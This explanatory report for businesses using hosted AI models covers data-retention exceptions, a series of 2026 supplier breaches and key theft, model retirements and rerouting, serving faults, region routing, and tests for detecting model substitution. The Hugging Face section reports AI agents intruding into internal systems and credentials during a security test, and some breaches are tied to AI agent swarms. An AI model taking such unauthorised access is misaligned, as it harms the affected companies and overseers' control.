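Notion tells its enterprise customers that most of the models it uses keep no text after answering. On its cheaper plans, a model provider may keep text for up to 30 days. The enterprise promise does not cover features that require Notion itself to store text, such as chat history and Insights. Notion was therefore allowed to keep its users' conversations and send them to Fireworks later for analysis.

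Fireworks had promised Notion by contract that it would not retain the data. Notion wrote on a help page, quoted by Cornelißen, that its investigation found "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". An enterprise customer who read Notion's terms carefully would have known that Notion stored the conversations, but could not have known that Fireworks did too.

Fireworks AI says on its security page that it does not store prompts or answers for open models unless the user explicitly opts in. In its 9 November notice, the company said that its inference service (which answers requests) and two other products keep no data by default, and that it had found no effect on them. The notice did not mention Notion or explain why Fireworks had Notion's data.

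Both companies could be right if Notion's jobs ran through some other product or setting. Another Fireworks AI page lists the Responses API as an exception to the company's promise. This interface stores prompts, answers and tool calls for up to 30 days unless the request turns storage off, so a customer's text can be stored without the customer asking for it. That is hard to reconcile with an explicit opt-in. Neither company has said that Notion used this interface. Fireworks also lets administrators of enterprise accounts block any request that would store text.

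Such exceptions are common. The promise in Mistral's *Zero data retention* covers only stateless calls, which the provider can complete without saving anything for later. A feature that continues a conversation the next day cannot be stateless unless the application resends the whole conversation.

The table lists features that can store text even for a customer who wants zero data retention.

| Provider | Feature | What the customer can do |
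|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | Responses API, with storage on by default | Turn storage off in each request, or have an administrator block it |
| OpenAI | Any endpoint that is not eligible for zero data retention | Check the list before using an endpoint |
| Google Cloud | Answers that draw on Google Maps | Avoid the feature, because its storage cannot be turned off |
| Google Cloud | Interactions API, when a request turns storage on | Leave storage off |
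| Google Cloud | Logging of requests and responses to the customer's own database | Leave it off, as it is by default |
| Google's Gemini API | Answers that draw on Google Search, stored for 30 days | Avoid the feature |

OpenAI warns that an endpoint ineligible for zero data retention may keep data even when the customer has that setting switched on. A developer who adds a feature that uses such an endpoint could therefore cause customers' text to be stored without changing any privacy setting. *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* describes a Google Cloud logging feature that stores the text for the customer's benefit. The log is useful in an investigation, but an intruder in the customer's cloud account could also read it.

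Providers also record prompts and answers to check for abuse, and they treat these logs differently from conversations saved for a feature. Once Google approves a Gemini project for zero data retention, it removes the text and identifying details such as network addresses before it writes the log. Anthropic exempts flagged text from its zero data retention promise.

Zero data retention also does not protect account records, stored keys or files that a customer has uploaded on purpose. Even if Fireworks kept its promise to Notion, it would still have lost its customers' billing details.

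### Why customers can seldom verify it

A model's answer looks the same whether or not the provider keeps a copy. Customers can check their own settings and, if the provider supports it, try to retrieve an earlier answer. If this works, the provider has stored the answer, but even if it returns an error, the text may still be in a log or backup that customers cannot reach.

Outside audits give some assurance. Fireworks had a SOC 2 Type II report, for which an independent auditor examines whether a company's security controls worked over a period of time. It was also certified under three International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards, which cover security, privacy and AI management. Notion required equivalent standards from its suppliers, reviewed their practices before hiring them and signed written agreements, but it did not learn about the stored data until after the theft.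 Such audits examine a company's controls in general and may never cover the endpoint and settings that one customer uses. Notion now plans to audit its most important suppliers itself and check whether they keep their promises about data retention.

A deployer has more control over what it sends. After the theft, Notion's software could mark likely credentials in the stolen conversations. If Notion had run a similar check before sending the conversations to Fireworks, it could have removed many of the keys. The check would have missed some, as Cursor's experience shows, and names and contract terms are harder to recognise than keys.

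A deployer can also send conversations less often or keep them for a shorter time. Insights needed the chats' content to categorize them, but may not have needed every word. Removing text makes the analysis less accurate, so a company has to decide how much accuracy it is willing to lose.

### Companies that hold keys for many customers

Some suppliers have to store customers' provider keys to do their job. Braintrust, which sells tools for testing and monitoring AI applications, uses its customers' keys to call models for them. It disclosed a breach in May 2026 and at first confirmed that one customer was affected. Three more had reported suspicious jumps in their AI usage, according to Security Affairs' *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks*. Before it knew whether these cases were connected, Braintrust warned the administrators of every organisation that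 had stored a provider key with it.

SecurityWeek reports that Braintrust advised customers to delete or revoke their stored keys, enter new ones and check the timestamps to confirm the change. Deleting a key from Braintrust's settings page removes Braintrust's copy, but a stolen copy still works until the customer revokes the key at the company that issued it, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A new timestamp at Braintrust shows only that someone has saved a new key there.

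Jaime Blasco, the technology chief of Nudge Security, told SecurityWeek that Braintrust had probably stored keys for Notion, Dropbox, Stripe and other large companies. Blasco did not claim that these keys had been stolen, but argued that one such breach can spread to dozens of provider accounts. Each customer then has to replace its own keys, and some may not remember giving Braintrust one.

The run of breaches in October 2026 affected many more platforms of this kind. Read and McCarthy list nine that disclosed incidents during the month:

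- Fireworks (6 October)
- Andromeda (9 October)
- Zeabur (14 October)
- Lightning AI (15 October)
- OpenCode (16–17 October)
- Railway (20 October)
- Warp (23 October)
- CommandCode (28 October)
- Northflank (30 October)

By 3 November they had added Nvidia's Brev, Trigger.dev and Chainstack.

Many of these companies run other people's applications or coding agents, so they store the environment variables those programs need. In all the public reports, intruders searched for these variables, especially ones that gave access to AI models. Fireworks, Zeabur and Lightning AI blamed their breaches on stolen credentials, Railway on a weakness in the systems that build customers' software, and Warp on an outside supplier. OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, traced its breach to an old system.

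Read and McCarthy found no flaw or shared component connecting all the cases. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp each reported signs of a swarm of AI agents, and Andromeda called its breach part of an industry-wide attack. The similar targets and timing may point to one campaign, but several groups seeking the same profitable keys could also explain them.

According to posts on social media, someone used keys stored at Railway to steal about $371,000 in cryptocurrency, and some OpenCode users received bills of hundreds or thousands of dollars. Zeabur announced that it would close because of its breach.

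At the end of October, most of the platforms were still investigating and had published few technical details. Northflank had only just disclosed its incident. Customers who had stored a provider key with one of these companies had good reason to revoke it at the first notice, since replacing a key that nobody has stolen takes a few minutes of work or causes a short outage. They also needed to replace database passwords, cloud credentials and anything else secret they had stored in the same settings.

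### A breach that exposed only account details

In November 2025, a breach at Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI had used to study how customers used its API website, exposed account details of people who used OpenAI's API. A limited number of ChatGPT users were also affected because they had logged in to that site or sent a request to the help centre. The intruder did not enter OpenAI's own systems or obtain API keys or prompts, and could not call a model with the account details alone.

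Replacing API keys does little after a breach like this, because the thief does not have them. The main danger is phishing. A thief who knows that someone manages an OpenAI account can pose as OpenAI and ask that person to sign in or paste a key. The billing records from Fireworks would also help a thief choose targets, since they show which customers spend the most.

### Whether an intruder changed a model

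An intruder who can write to a provider's systems might alter a model as well as copy data. This was a worry when Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for the public to download, disclosed an intrusion on 16 July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous system of AI agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services used. OpenAI (2026) later reported that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal security test.

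Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users share on the site). It was still checking whether the breach had affected partner or customer data.

People who download a model can check part of this themselves. If they recorded a file's hash before the intrusion, they can download the file again and compare the hashes. A hash published on the same site is weaker evidence, because an intruder who can replace the file might also be able to replace the hash.

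Fireworks said that intruders had obtained some customers' model files. Copying a model does not change the version in use, but customers who send requests to a hosted model have no file to compare, so they have to rely on the provider's investigation to know that the intruders only copied the files.

### What customers could check for themselves

| What the breach affected | Cases | What a customer could check | What a customer could not check |
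|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | Fireworks, Braintrust, OpenCode | Usage at the company that issued the key, and whether the old key still works | Whether a thief has an unused copy |
| Prompts and answers | Notion's chats, Cursor's session records | Its own copy of the text, or the file of affected text if the supplier provides one | How many copies the supplier kept, and who has the stolen text now |
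| Account details | Mixpanel, Fireworks | What information it had given the supplier | Which records the thief copied |
| Model integrity | Hugging Face, which found no tampering | A downloaded file against an earlier hash | The weights of a model that runs only on the provider's machines |

A customer can revoke a stolen key within minutes without the supplier's help, even if the first notice is vague or wrong, but stolen text cannot be revoked. Notion could not tell its users what they had lost until it received the affected data from Fireworks, six days after the first notice.

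## How the model or the region behind an endpoint changes

Providers replace models, update the software that runs them and move requests between data centres, while the deployer's application keeps sending the same request. Naming a snapshot fixes the model's version, but not the software or the data centre.

### The parts that change separately

| Part | Who changes it | Notice | Does the response show it? |
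|---|---|---|---|
| API version | The deployer or its client library, from the versions the provider offers | In the provider's documentation | Mostly through errors or a changed format |
| Alias target | The provider | Sometimes, by email | Often, if the response names the snapshot |
| Snapshot | The deployer, until the provider retires it | From the same day to six months | Through an error, unless the provider reroutes the request |
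| Added instructions and safety filters | The provider or a gateway | Seldom | Sometimes, as a refusal or extra input tokens |
| Serving software and numerical precision | The provider | Seldom | No |
| Hardware | The provider | Seldom | No |
| Region | The provider, within the routing option the deployer chose | A list of possible regions | On Amazon Bedrock, a separate log shows it |

The API version sets the format of requests and responses. Anthropic identifies each version by a date, which the client library normally sends with every request, so an old application can keep the old format. A new version can also remove a setting for every model, as Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains. Version 2026-10-21 removed temperature, top_p and top_k, which control how randomly the model chooses each token. Under that version, a request that includes any of them gets an error. Under older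 API versions, Claude models from 4.7 onwards reject any value except the default. Some deployers used to set the temperature to zero to make answers more repeatable, which they can't do on the newer models.

Providers can add instructions to a request or screen it with safety filters, and products that bundle a model with tools add much more. On 17 September 2026, Google released a new version of its Antigravity agent, which writes and runs code, and it shut down the old version 18 days later. Applications that read only the agent's final answer needed only the new name. Those that ran the agent's tools on their own machines also needed new code, because Google had renamed most of the tools and their settings. On 12 November, Google made Gemini 4 Hydrogen the agent's default model, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of Google's announcements. An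 application that relied on the default would have moved to a different model even if it still requested the same agent.

Serving software runs the model's weights, dividing the calculation among many chips and picking each token of the answer. The number of digits the chips keep at each step is called numerical precision. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues*. The company aims for the same quality on all of them, but each kind of chip needs its own optimisations, so a fault can affect customers on one kind without affecting the others.

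### What happens when a provider retires a model

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google's Gemini API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliases | Undated names such as gpt-5 | Undated names up to the 4.5 generation | Names ending in "latest" |
| Promised notice | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised and image models, perhaps two weeks for previews | 60 days for publicly released models | Two weeks for previews and before a "latest" name moves |
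| Requests after retirement | Fail | Fail with a "not found" error | Fail for some models; for others, go to a replacement |

OpenAI reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October 2026, it announced that it would shut down its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 text models in three months, without explaining why they did not get six months' notice. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the versions that customers have trained further on their own data.

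Switching from an OpenAI model snapshot to its alias doesn't necessarily postpone the shutdown. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether gpt-5-mini would still work after gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 was shut down. OpenAI now lists both names for shutdown on 11 December 2026. It has also changed its recommended replacement, from gpt-5.4-mini at the time of the question to gpt-6.1-terra. A deployer that tested gpt-5.4-mini can still use it, but will face another retirement sooner than with gpt-6.1-terra.

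Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, and the alias claude-sonnet-4-5 stopped working along with the dated snapshot. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its own API, but tells cloud customers to check the dates themselves. Anthropic's dates apply to Claude Platform on AWS, but Amazon Bedrock sets its own, so the same model can disappear from the two services on different days. Anthropic also publishes an earliest retirement date for each active model. Claude Fable 5.2 will stay until at least 9 November 2027. Claude Haiku 4.5 was still active in December 2026, although its earliest retirement date was 15 October.

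In December 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* described a shutdown as the point at which the endpoint is no longer available. During 2026, Google began sending requests for some withdrawn models to newer ones instead. Google still advises most live applications to use a specific stable model because, it says, stable models "usually don't change". One of these, gemini-3.7-flash, came out on 13 August 2026 with an introductory price that was to last until the end of the year. On 8 October, a release note announced both that the model was deprecated and that requests for it were going to gemini-3.8-flash.

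The table shows how long several models were or will be available under their own names. For OpenAI and Anthropic models, the period starts on the date in the snapshot's name.

| Model | End date | Time available | Notice | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months | 3 months | Requests fail |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | 6 months | Requests fail |
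| claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months | 61 days | Requests fail |
| gemini-2.5-pro | 1 December 2026 | 17 months | 29 days | Goes to gemini-3.8-flash |
| gemini-4-argon | 15 December 2026 | 9 weeks | 14 days | Goes to gemini-4-carbon |
| gemini-3.7-flash | 8 October 2026 | 8 weeks | None in the release notes | Goes to gemini-3.8-flash |

A customer also needs to know which of a company's platforms it uses. Google Cloud typically returns a "not found" error when a request names a retired model, while the Gemini API might reroute the same request. Retirement dates can differ too. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a developer on Google's forum noticed that the model had no shutdown date on the Gemini API but was due to retire on Google Cloud on 20 October 2026.

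### Automatic fallback to another model

Rerouting is one form of automatic fallback, in which a different model answers when the requested one is unavailable. It avoids a sudden outage, but the request may still fail if the new model works differently. Before Google began rerouting Gemini 2.5 Pro, Releasebot reported several incompatible changes in Gemini 3.8 Flash. For instance, the newer model does not accept the old sampling settings or let an application write the opening words of the answer.

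The cost can also change, because Google charges rerouted requests at the new model's rates. Gemini 4 Argon and its replacement, Carbon, both cost $20 per million output tokens, but Carbon can use more thinking tokens (the text a model generates while working through a problem), which count as output. If a task that took 2,000 output tokens on Argon took 3,000 on Carbon, its output would cost six cents instead of four. Carbon might also take longer, and an application with a fixed timeout could lose the answer.

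Gateways and applications can have fallbacks of their own. Suppose the shop's gateway tries Claude first and a Gemini model if that request fails. This is useful when Anthropic is briefly overloaded. But if the gateway treats every error the same way, it will also switch when Anthropic retires the Claude snapshot the shop uses. Gemini will then answer every request, while customers still see a working assistant. A safer gateway uses the fallback for temporary errors, such as a rate limit, and alerts the deployer when the provider reports that a model no longer exists.

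The deployer also has to accept the second provider's terms before any fallback happens. The shop may have arranged zero data retention with Anthropic but not with Google, so a brief outage could send customers' text to a company that stores it.

### What a new version does to an application

A newer model is usually better overall, but an application may depend on incidental behavior of the older one. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's models in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from others fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

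Much of the fall in the programming test score came from formatting. The June version put marks around its code that tell a chat window to display it as code, and the researchers' test treated the marks as part of the code. When the researchers removed the marks, the June version did better than the March version.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also objected that the first version of the study tested the models only on prime numbers, so a model could score 100% by always answering "prime". When they tried numbers that weren't prime, they found that neither version was good at the task, because the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime".

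These objections weaken the claim that GPT-4 lost ability, but an application that ran the model's code directly still stopped working in June. The remedy depends on the cause, since a few lines of code can remove the marks, but a real loss of ability calls for a different model or new instructions.

A replacement model can also be worse at a particular task. In the forum thread *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a developer described losing a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that had done one simple task reliably. The developer reported that Gemini 3 Flash invented information 90% of the time on the same task and that Gemini 3.1 was too slow and expensive. This is one person's experience with one task, so it is weak evidence about the models in general. Google had given three weeks' notice, which is little time to find and solve such a problem.

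### How three faults degraded Claude in 2025

Answers can also get worse while the model's name and weights stay the same. In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults in Anthropic's serving systems degraded some of Claude's answers. Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of the faults.

The most widespread was a routing fault. From 5 August, Anthropic sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming one-million-token context window, and these servers gave worse answers. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change accidentally sent many more ordinary requests to them. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

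About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to a wrong server. This can happen even when only a small share of requests is misrouted, because each user sends many. If every message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of at least one going to a wrong server. The chances were not in fact independent, because Anthropic's routing is "sticky", meaning that a follow-up request tends to go to the same server as the one before it. Some users therefore got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing, so their reports seemed to contradict each other.

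The share of requests affected also depended on how customers reached Claude. On Amazon Bedrock the routing fault peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google Cloud it stayed below 0.0004%. The other two faults affected only Anthropic's own service. A deployer with access to both Anthropic's service and Bedrock could have sent the same requests to each and found a difference. That would have suggested a fault in the service rather than in its own application.

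The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on the TPU servers. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious error. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September.

The third bug came from numerical precision. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and Anthropic's software then removes the very unlikely ones before choosing at random from the rest. On TPUs, some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits. When two tokens had almost the same probability, the steps could rank them differently, and the most probable token sometimes dropped out. Anthropic had worked around the problem in December 2024.

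On 26 August 2025, Anthropic's engineers released what they believed was a proper repair and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens, which now sometimes returned completely wrong results. The fault depended on factors such as how many requests the chips were processing together, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and found reports consistent with it for Opus 3. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4, but undid the change there as a precaution. It also switched to a slower, exact method.

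Anthropic began investigating in late August, about three weeks after the routing fault began, and deployed the first repair for that fault on 4 September, 30 days after it began. Anthropic had found the causes of all three faults by 12 September, according to its status page entry for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025). It closed the incident on 17 September, although the routing repair was still being rolled out to Bedrock.

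Anthropic's tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, so they had trouble finding examples. The company has since developed more sensitive tests and promised to run them continuously on the live service. It also stated that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, though customers have no direct way to check this.

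Choosing a snapshot gave no protection, because the faults affected requests that named the right model. A deployer's own monitoring would probably also have missed the early stage. When the routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, a daily test of 100 unrelated requests had a 45% chance of missing it entirely on any given day, and a single affected request might have produced only a slightly poor answer. At the peak of 16%, about 16 of the 100 requests would have been affected.

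Anthropic published another postmortem in April 2026, about Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reports that some users had cancelled their subscriptions, security professionals had warned about the quality of the tool's code, and a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD had called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Some users were angry that Anthropic had, in their view, dismissed their complaints for too long. Claude Code adds its own instructions and tools to the model, so poor results alone don't show that the model has changed. In both years customers noticed a problem before the company explained it, so dated test results of its own can help a deployer report a fault.

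### Where a request runs

A deployer on a cloud platform normally sends requests to one region, but the model may run in another. On Bedrock, a request can stay in a single region, move within a geographic zone such as the US or the EU, or go to any supported commercial region worldwide. AWS calls the region that receives the request the "source region" and the regions where it may run the "destination regions". Wider routing gives AWS more machines to choose from when one region is busy.

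The deployer selects a zone through an inference profile, a name that combines a model with a list of regions. AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference* gives an example with Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. An application in Virginia sends a request to the region us-east-1, using a model name that begins with "us.".
2. Bedrock looks up the profile, which allows us-east-1, us-east-2 in Ohio and us-west-2 in Oregon.
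3. It picks one of the three according to demand and available capacity, and sends the request there over AWS's own encrypted network.
4. The model runs in that region, and the answer returns through us-east-1.
5. AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, records the call in us-east-1. A field called inferenceRegion, inside additionalEventData, shows where the model ran.

If the model name begins with "global." instead, the request may leave the country. The name can still contain a dated snapshot, as in global.anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1:0, but that fixes only the model version, not where the request is processed. The sample code in AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* connects to us-east-1 and uses a global name, so a developer who copies it could easily assume that the request stays in Virginia.

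#### Data-location duties

Many contracts and some laws restrict where a company may process or store personal data. With geographic routing, AWS stores data only in the source region but may send prompts and answers to another region in the zone for processing. A German clinic that has promised to keep patients' data within the EU might be able to use the EU profile. If it has promised to process the data only in Germany, it needs a fixed German region.

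AWS can route requests to regions that the customer has switched off or never enabled. A company-wide access rule can block them, but when AWS checks permission for the global part of a request, it labels the region "unspecified" instead of naming the real destination. A rule that forbids a few named regions doesn't match that label, so it lets global requests through, even to the forbidden regions. A rule that allows only named regions blocks global requests until someone adds "unspecified" to the list. AWS also provides a rule that forbids global routing altogether.

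Access rules can also break geographic routing. If a company allows only us-east-1 but uses the US profile, requests fail when Bedrock tries to send them to Ohio or Oregon. In the application, this can look like an occasional fault in the model.

#### Model versions and investigations

A strict location rule can limit the choice of model, because AWS does not offer every model in every region and provides global routing only for some. A deployer tied to one region may have to wait for a new model and may have fewer replacements when an old one is retired. Before committing to a region, the deployer should check that it offers both the current model and the likely next one.

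A deployer can use AWS CloudTrail to find out later where a request ran. For ordinary Bedrock calls, CloudTrail records details such as the time and region by default, but not the text, and keeps them in an event history for 90 days. This can be too short after a supplier breach. Fireworks told its customers on 17 November that intruders had first entered its systems on 3 August. A customer that had stored an AWS key with Fireworks and opened its event history on the day it was told would have found no records for the first 16 days, because the history went back only to 19 August. A deployer can keep the records longer, but must arrange this in advance.

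CloudTrail keeps the entries for globally routed requests in the source region, so an investigator doesn't have to search every region for them. But someone with a stolen key can choose a different source region, as the key-testing scripts do, so the investigator still has to check every region the key could call.

### Pinning a snapshot or following an alias

Pinning a model means naming a snapshot in every request. The deployer's test results then remain a fair guide to what customers will get, and if answers change, a change of version is an unlikely cause. The deployer can also investigate an old complaint by sending the same request to the same version, as long as the provider still offers it to that account. In September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had already used them, so an investigator with a new account could not have repeated an old request.

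A pinned model also keeps its faults. If researchers find a way to make it ignore its safety training, the provider may fix this only in a newer version. A deployer that uses an alias gets such fixes sooner and without doing anything, but the same update can also make some answers worse, at a time the deployer did not choose. Google promises an email two weeks before it points a "latest" alias to a new model, which may be a preview. The alias gemini-flash-latest moved to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to the stable Gemini 3.5 Flash in May.

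Among the three providers, it is mainly Google's "latest" aliases that save a deployer from having to change model names when a snapshot retires, because they pass from one model generation to the next. The aliases gpt-5 and claude-sonnet-4-5 each belong to one version of a model and retire with it, so a deployer that uses them can get an unannounced change and still have to migrate by a deadline. Newer Claude models don't offer a choice between alias and snapshot, since their undated names are snapshots.

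For an application whose answers feed into other software or affect people's money, health or legal position, pinning is the better default. An alias is reasonable for a tool whose users read each answer and can ignore a bad one. A deployer can also pin its live application and run its tests on the alias to get early warning of how the next version will behave. Pinning only works if somebody is responsible for upgrades. Otherwise, the deployer will first learn of a retirement when its requests fail or when customers start getting answers from an untested replacement.

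OpenAI includes a shutdown date in the list of models that an application can request, so a script that checks the list daily could warn the team months before a shutdown. Anthropic's console can export usage by key and model, which helps a deployer find forgotten programs that still call an old version.

### A staged upgrade

A deployer can move to a new version in stages, with a fixed set of test requests and a way to return to the old model. For the shop's support assistant, the upgrade might go as follows:

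1. Collect 300 real questions, with customers' names removed. Include rare and difficult ones, such as a lost parcel or a request for another customer's address, and write down what a good answer must contain.
2. Run the questions several times on both models with the same instructions and tools. Compare correct answers, refusals, tool calls, format, speed and cost.
3. Fix what the new model breaks. This may mean changing the instructions, removing a setting it rejects or reading its output differently.
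4. Send 5% of new conversations to the new model, and keep each conversation on one model from start to finish. Watch complaints, errors and the number of customers who ask for a person.
5. Raise the share to 25%, then to 100%, with several days at each level.
6. Keep the old model's name and instructions in the settings, so that one change restores them. Delete them only when the old model retires.

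Repeating each question helps separate a real change from the normal variation between answers, though small differences need a statistical test. Checking format separately from correctness avoids the confusion in the 2023 study. If the new model's code is correct but wrapped in formatting marks, the deployer will know that the third step can fix the problem.

The test questions should be stored outside the provider's own tools. OpenAI made its service for running such tests read-only and scheduled it to close on 30 November 2026, 11 days before the GPT-5 shutdown. A deployer that kept the only copy of its tests there would have had to move them while preparing to move its application.

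A deployer can return to the old model only while it is still available. Anthropic's 60 days' notice could allow two weeks of testing, two weeks of gradual introduction and a month in which the deployer can still switch back. Google gave 14 days' notice for Gemini 4 Argon, which hardly leaves time for the tests, and after 15 December requests for Argon will go to Carbon whether or not the tests are finished. A deployer that uses models on such short notice needs another fallback, such as a second model, perhaps from another provider, that has already passed the same tests.

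The shop can also run the fixed questions every week between upgrades on its pinned model. If the score suddenly falls, the shop can rule out its own recent changes, try another region or route, and send the provider dated examples.

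## Testing from outside whether a provider serves the stated model

A deployer that names a snapshot in every request still depends on the provider to run it. In model substitution, a provider or gateway serves a different model from the one the customer chose but still reports, and usually bills for, the chosen one. A gateway might do this by accident, or to save money, because a small model costs much less to run than a large one. Researchers have published many tests for substitution since 2024, most of which work better on open-weight models than on closed ones such as Claude.

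### What a test has to decide

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, treat substitution as a statistical question. The specified model gives answer y to prompt x with probability P_spec(y|x), and whatever runs behind the endpoint gives it with probability P_actual(y|x). The customer sees only a sample of answers drawn from P_actual. The tester assumes that the two distributions are equal for the prompts the customer uses and checks how unlikely the sample would be if that were true. This usually requires reference answers known to come from the specified model because the tester ran it or called the model maker's API directly.

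A false alarm occurs when the test flags an endpoint that serves the stated model, and a missed detection occurs when it passes one that serves a different model. Making a test more sensitive reduces missed detections but usually causes more false alarms.

Partial substitution is harder to find. If another model answers a share r of the requests, the customer samples from a mixture:

P_actual = (1 − r) × P_spec + r × P_alt

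If a provider uses a different model for a tenth of requests (r = 0.1), an average over the whole sample barely changes. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the stated model. Test prompts should therefore look like ordinary requests and stay private.

| Method | What the tester needs | Usable on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model its name | Ordinary access | Yes |
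| Benchmark scores | Ordinary access and known scores | Yes |
| Comparing samples of answers | Many answers and a trusted reference | Yes, with the model maker's own API as the reference |
| Scoring answers with the model's weights | A local copy of the model | No |
| Token probabilities | An API that returns them | On some APIs |
| Watermarked reasoning summaries | The provider's cooperation and an outside auditor | If the provider takes part |
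| Hardware attestation | The provider's cooperation and suitable chips | If the provider takes part |

### Names and benchmark scores

Cai and colleagues asked several open-weight models to identify themselves, 500 times each. The answers gave only the family and the developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. Fewer than 5% of answers to questions about size or numerical precision were right. Adding a hidden instruction that the model was Llama usually changed its answer. Asking a model to identify itself can therefore expose a careless swap between families, but not a swap to a smaller model in the same family or one that the provider hides.

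Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, can reveal a large loss of ability. They are poor at detecting a quantised copy of a model, which stores each weight with fewer digits and is cheaper to run. In Cai and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge benchmark and its quantised copy scored 77.8%. On a set of difficult science questions, the quantised copy scored higher, 33.2% against 29.6%. A provider that doesn't disclose its temperature setting can also blame a low score on the setting.

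Software that recognises a model's writing style has the same weakness. In earlier work, such software told different models apart about 98% of the time. When Cai and colleagues tried the approach on original and quantised copies of the same model, it was right about half the time, no better than guessing.

### Comparing samples of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that uses only the text of the answers. It works as follows:

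1. Send about 25 prompts, roughly ten times each, to the API and to a trusted copy of the model.
2. Compare the answers to each prompt in pairs, counting the positions where both have the same character.
3. Check whether answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do.
4. Work out how large a difference chance would produce, for instance by repeatedly shuffling the answers between the two groups and measuring again.

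In simulations with known changes, such as quantisation, the test's median detection rate was 77.4%. The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and flagged 11 of them. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some flagged endpoints differed from Meta's published weights as much as a completely different model would. The test could not show whether the provider had quantised the model, changed a setting or made a mistake.

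Partial substitution easily defeats this test. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of the genuine answers with answers from a quantised copy, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, which is as often as it would for an honest endpoint.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a test that asks an endpoint for random digits or strings. Models are bad at producing random numbers, and each has its own biases, such as favouring certain digits. IRIS needs only the returned text and a reference, so it can be used on closed models. The researchers collected answers from 17 models through OpenRouter and mixed them to imitate a gateway that substitutes another model 30% of the time. With 80 probes, IRIS detected the substitution in 85% of trials on average and wrongly flagged 1.7% of samples without substitution. These figures exclude 54 of the 272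 model pairs, mostly closely related models, that were too similar to separate well.

The researchers also used IRIS to compare real providers that offered the same open-weight model. It distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers, and the researchers attribute the differences to quantisation and low-level software. A sensitive test can therefore detect a difference between two services even when both run the model they name.

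### Honest providers with different settings

Providers choose the temperature, how many unlikely tokens to exclude and whether to penalise repeated words, and some add default instructions. They seldom document these choices, so an honest endpoint may match any one of many legitimate versions of P_spec. Testing against only one version will produce false alarms, but accepting all of them may let a substituted model pass.

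Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, published in October, separate the two by looking at individual answers. A changed setting shifts the whole batch, while partial substitution adds a few answers that look odd under any setting. The method needs a local copy of the claimed model:

1. For each token in an answer, calculate its surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives it.
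2. Subtract the surprise expected at that point, add up the differences over the answer, and divide by their standard deviation. The result, z, is near zero for a typical answer.
3. Choose one temperature for the whole batch that centres the z scores on zero. This removes most of the effect of the provider's settings.
4. Count the answers with z above 3, and flag the endpoint if there are more than a threshold allows.

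In symbols, z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ², where s is a token's surprise, H its expected value and σ² its variance, and the sums run over the answer's tokens. The researchers set the threshold by generating honest answers locally under 16 to 19 combinations of settings and using the most tolerant result.

The evaluation of the method covered 26 honest endpoints serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B, and six possible substitute models. The main collection contained 143,955 responses and cost about $30 in API charges. No honest endpoint was flagged in more than 6.9% of simulated audits. The table shows how often 200 requests were enough to detect 10% substitution. Short answers were limited to 30 tokens and generated at a fixed temperature, while long answers could reach 400 tokens and used the provider's default settings.

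| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from an independent provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
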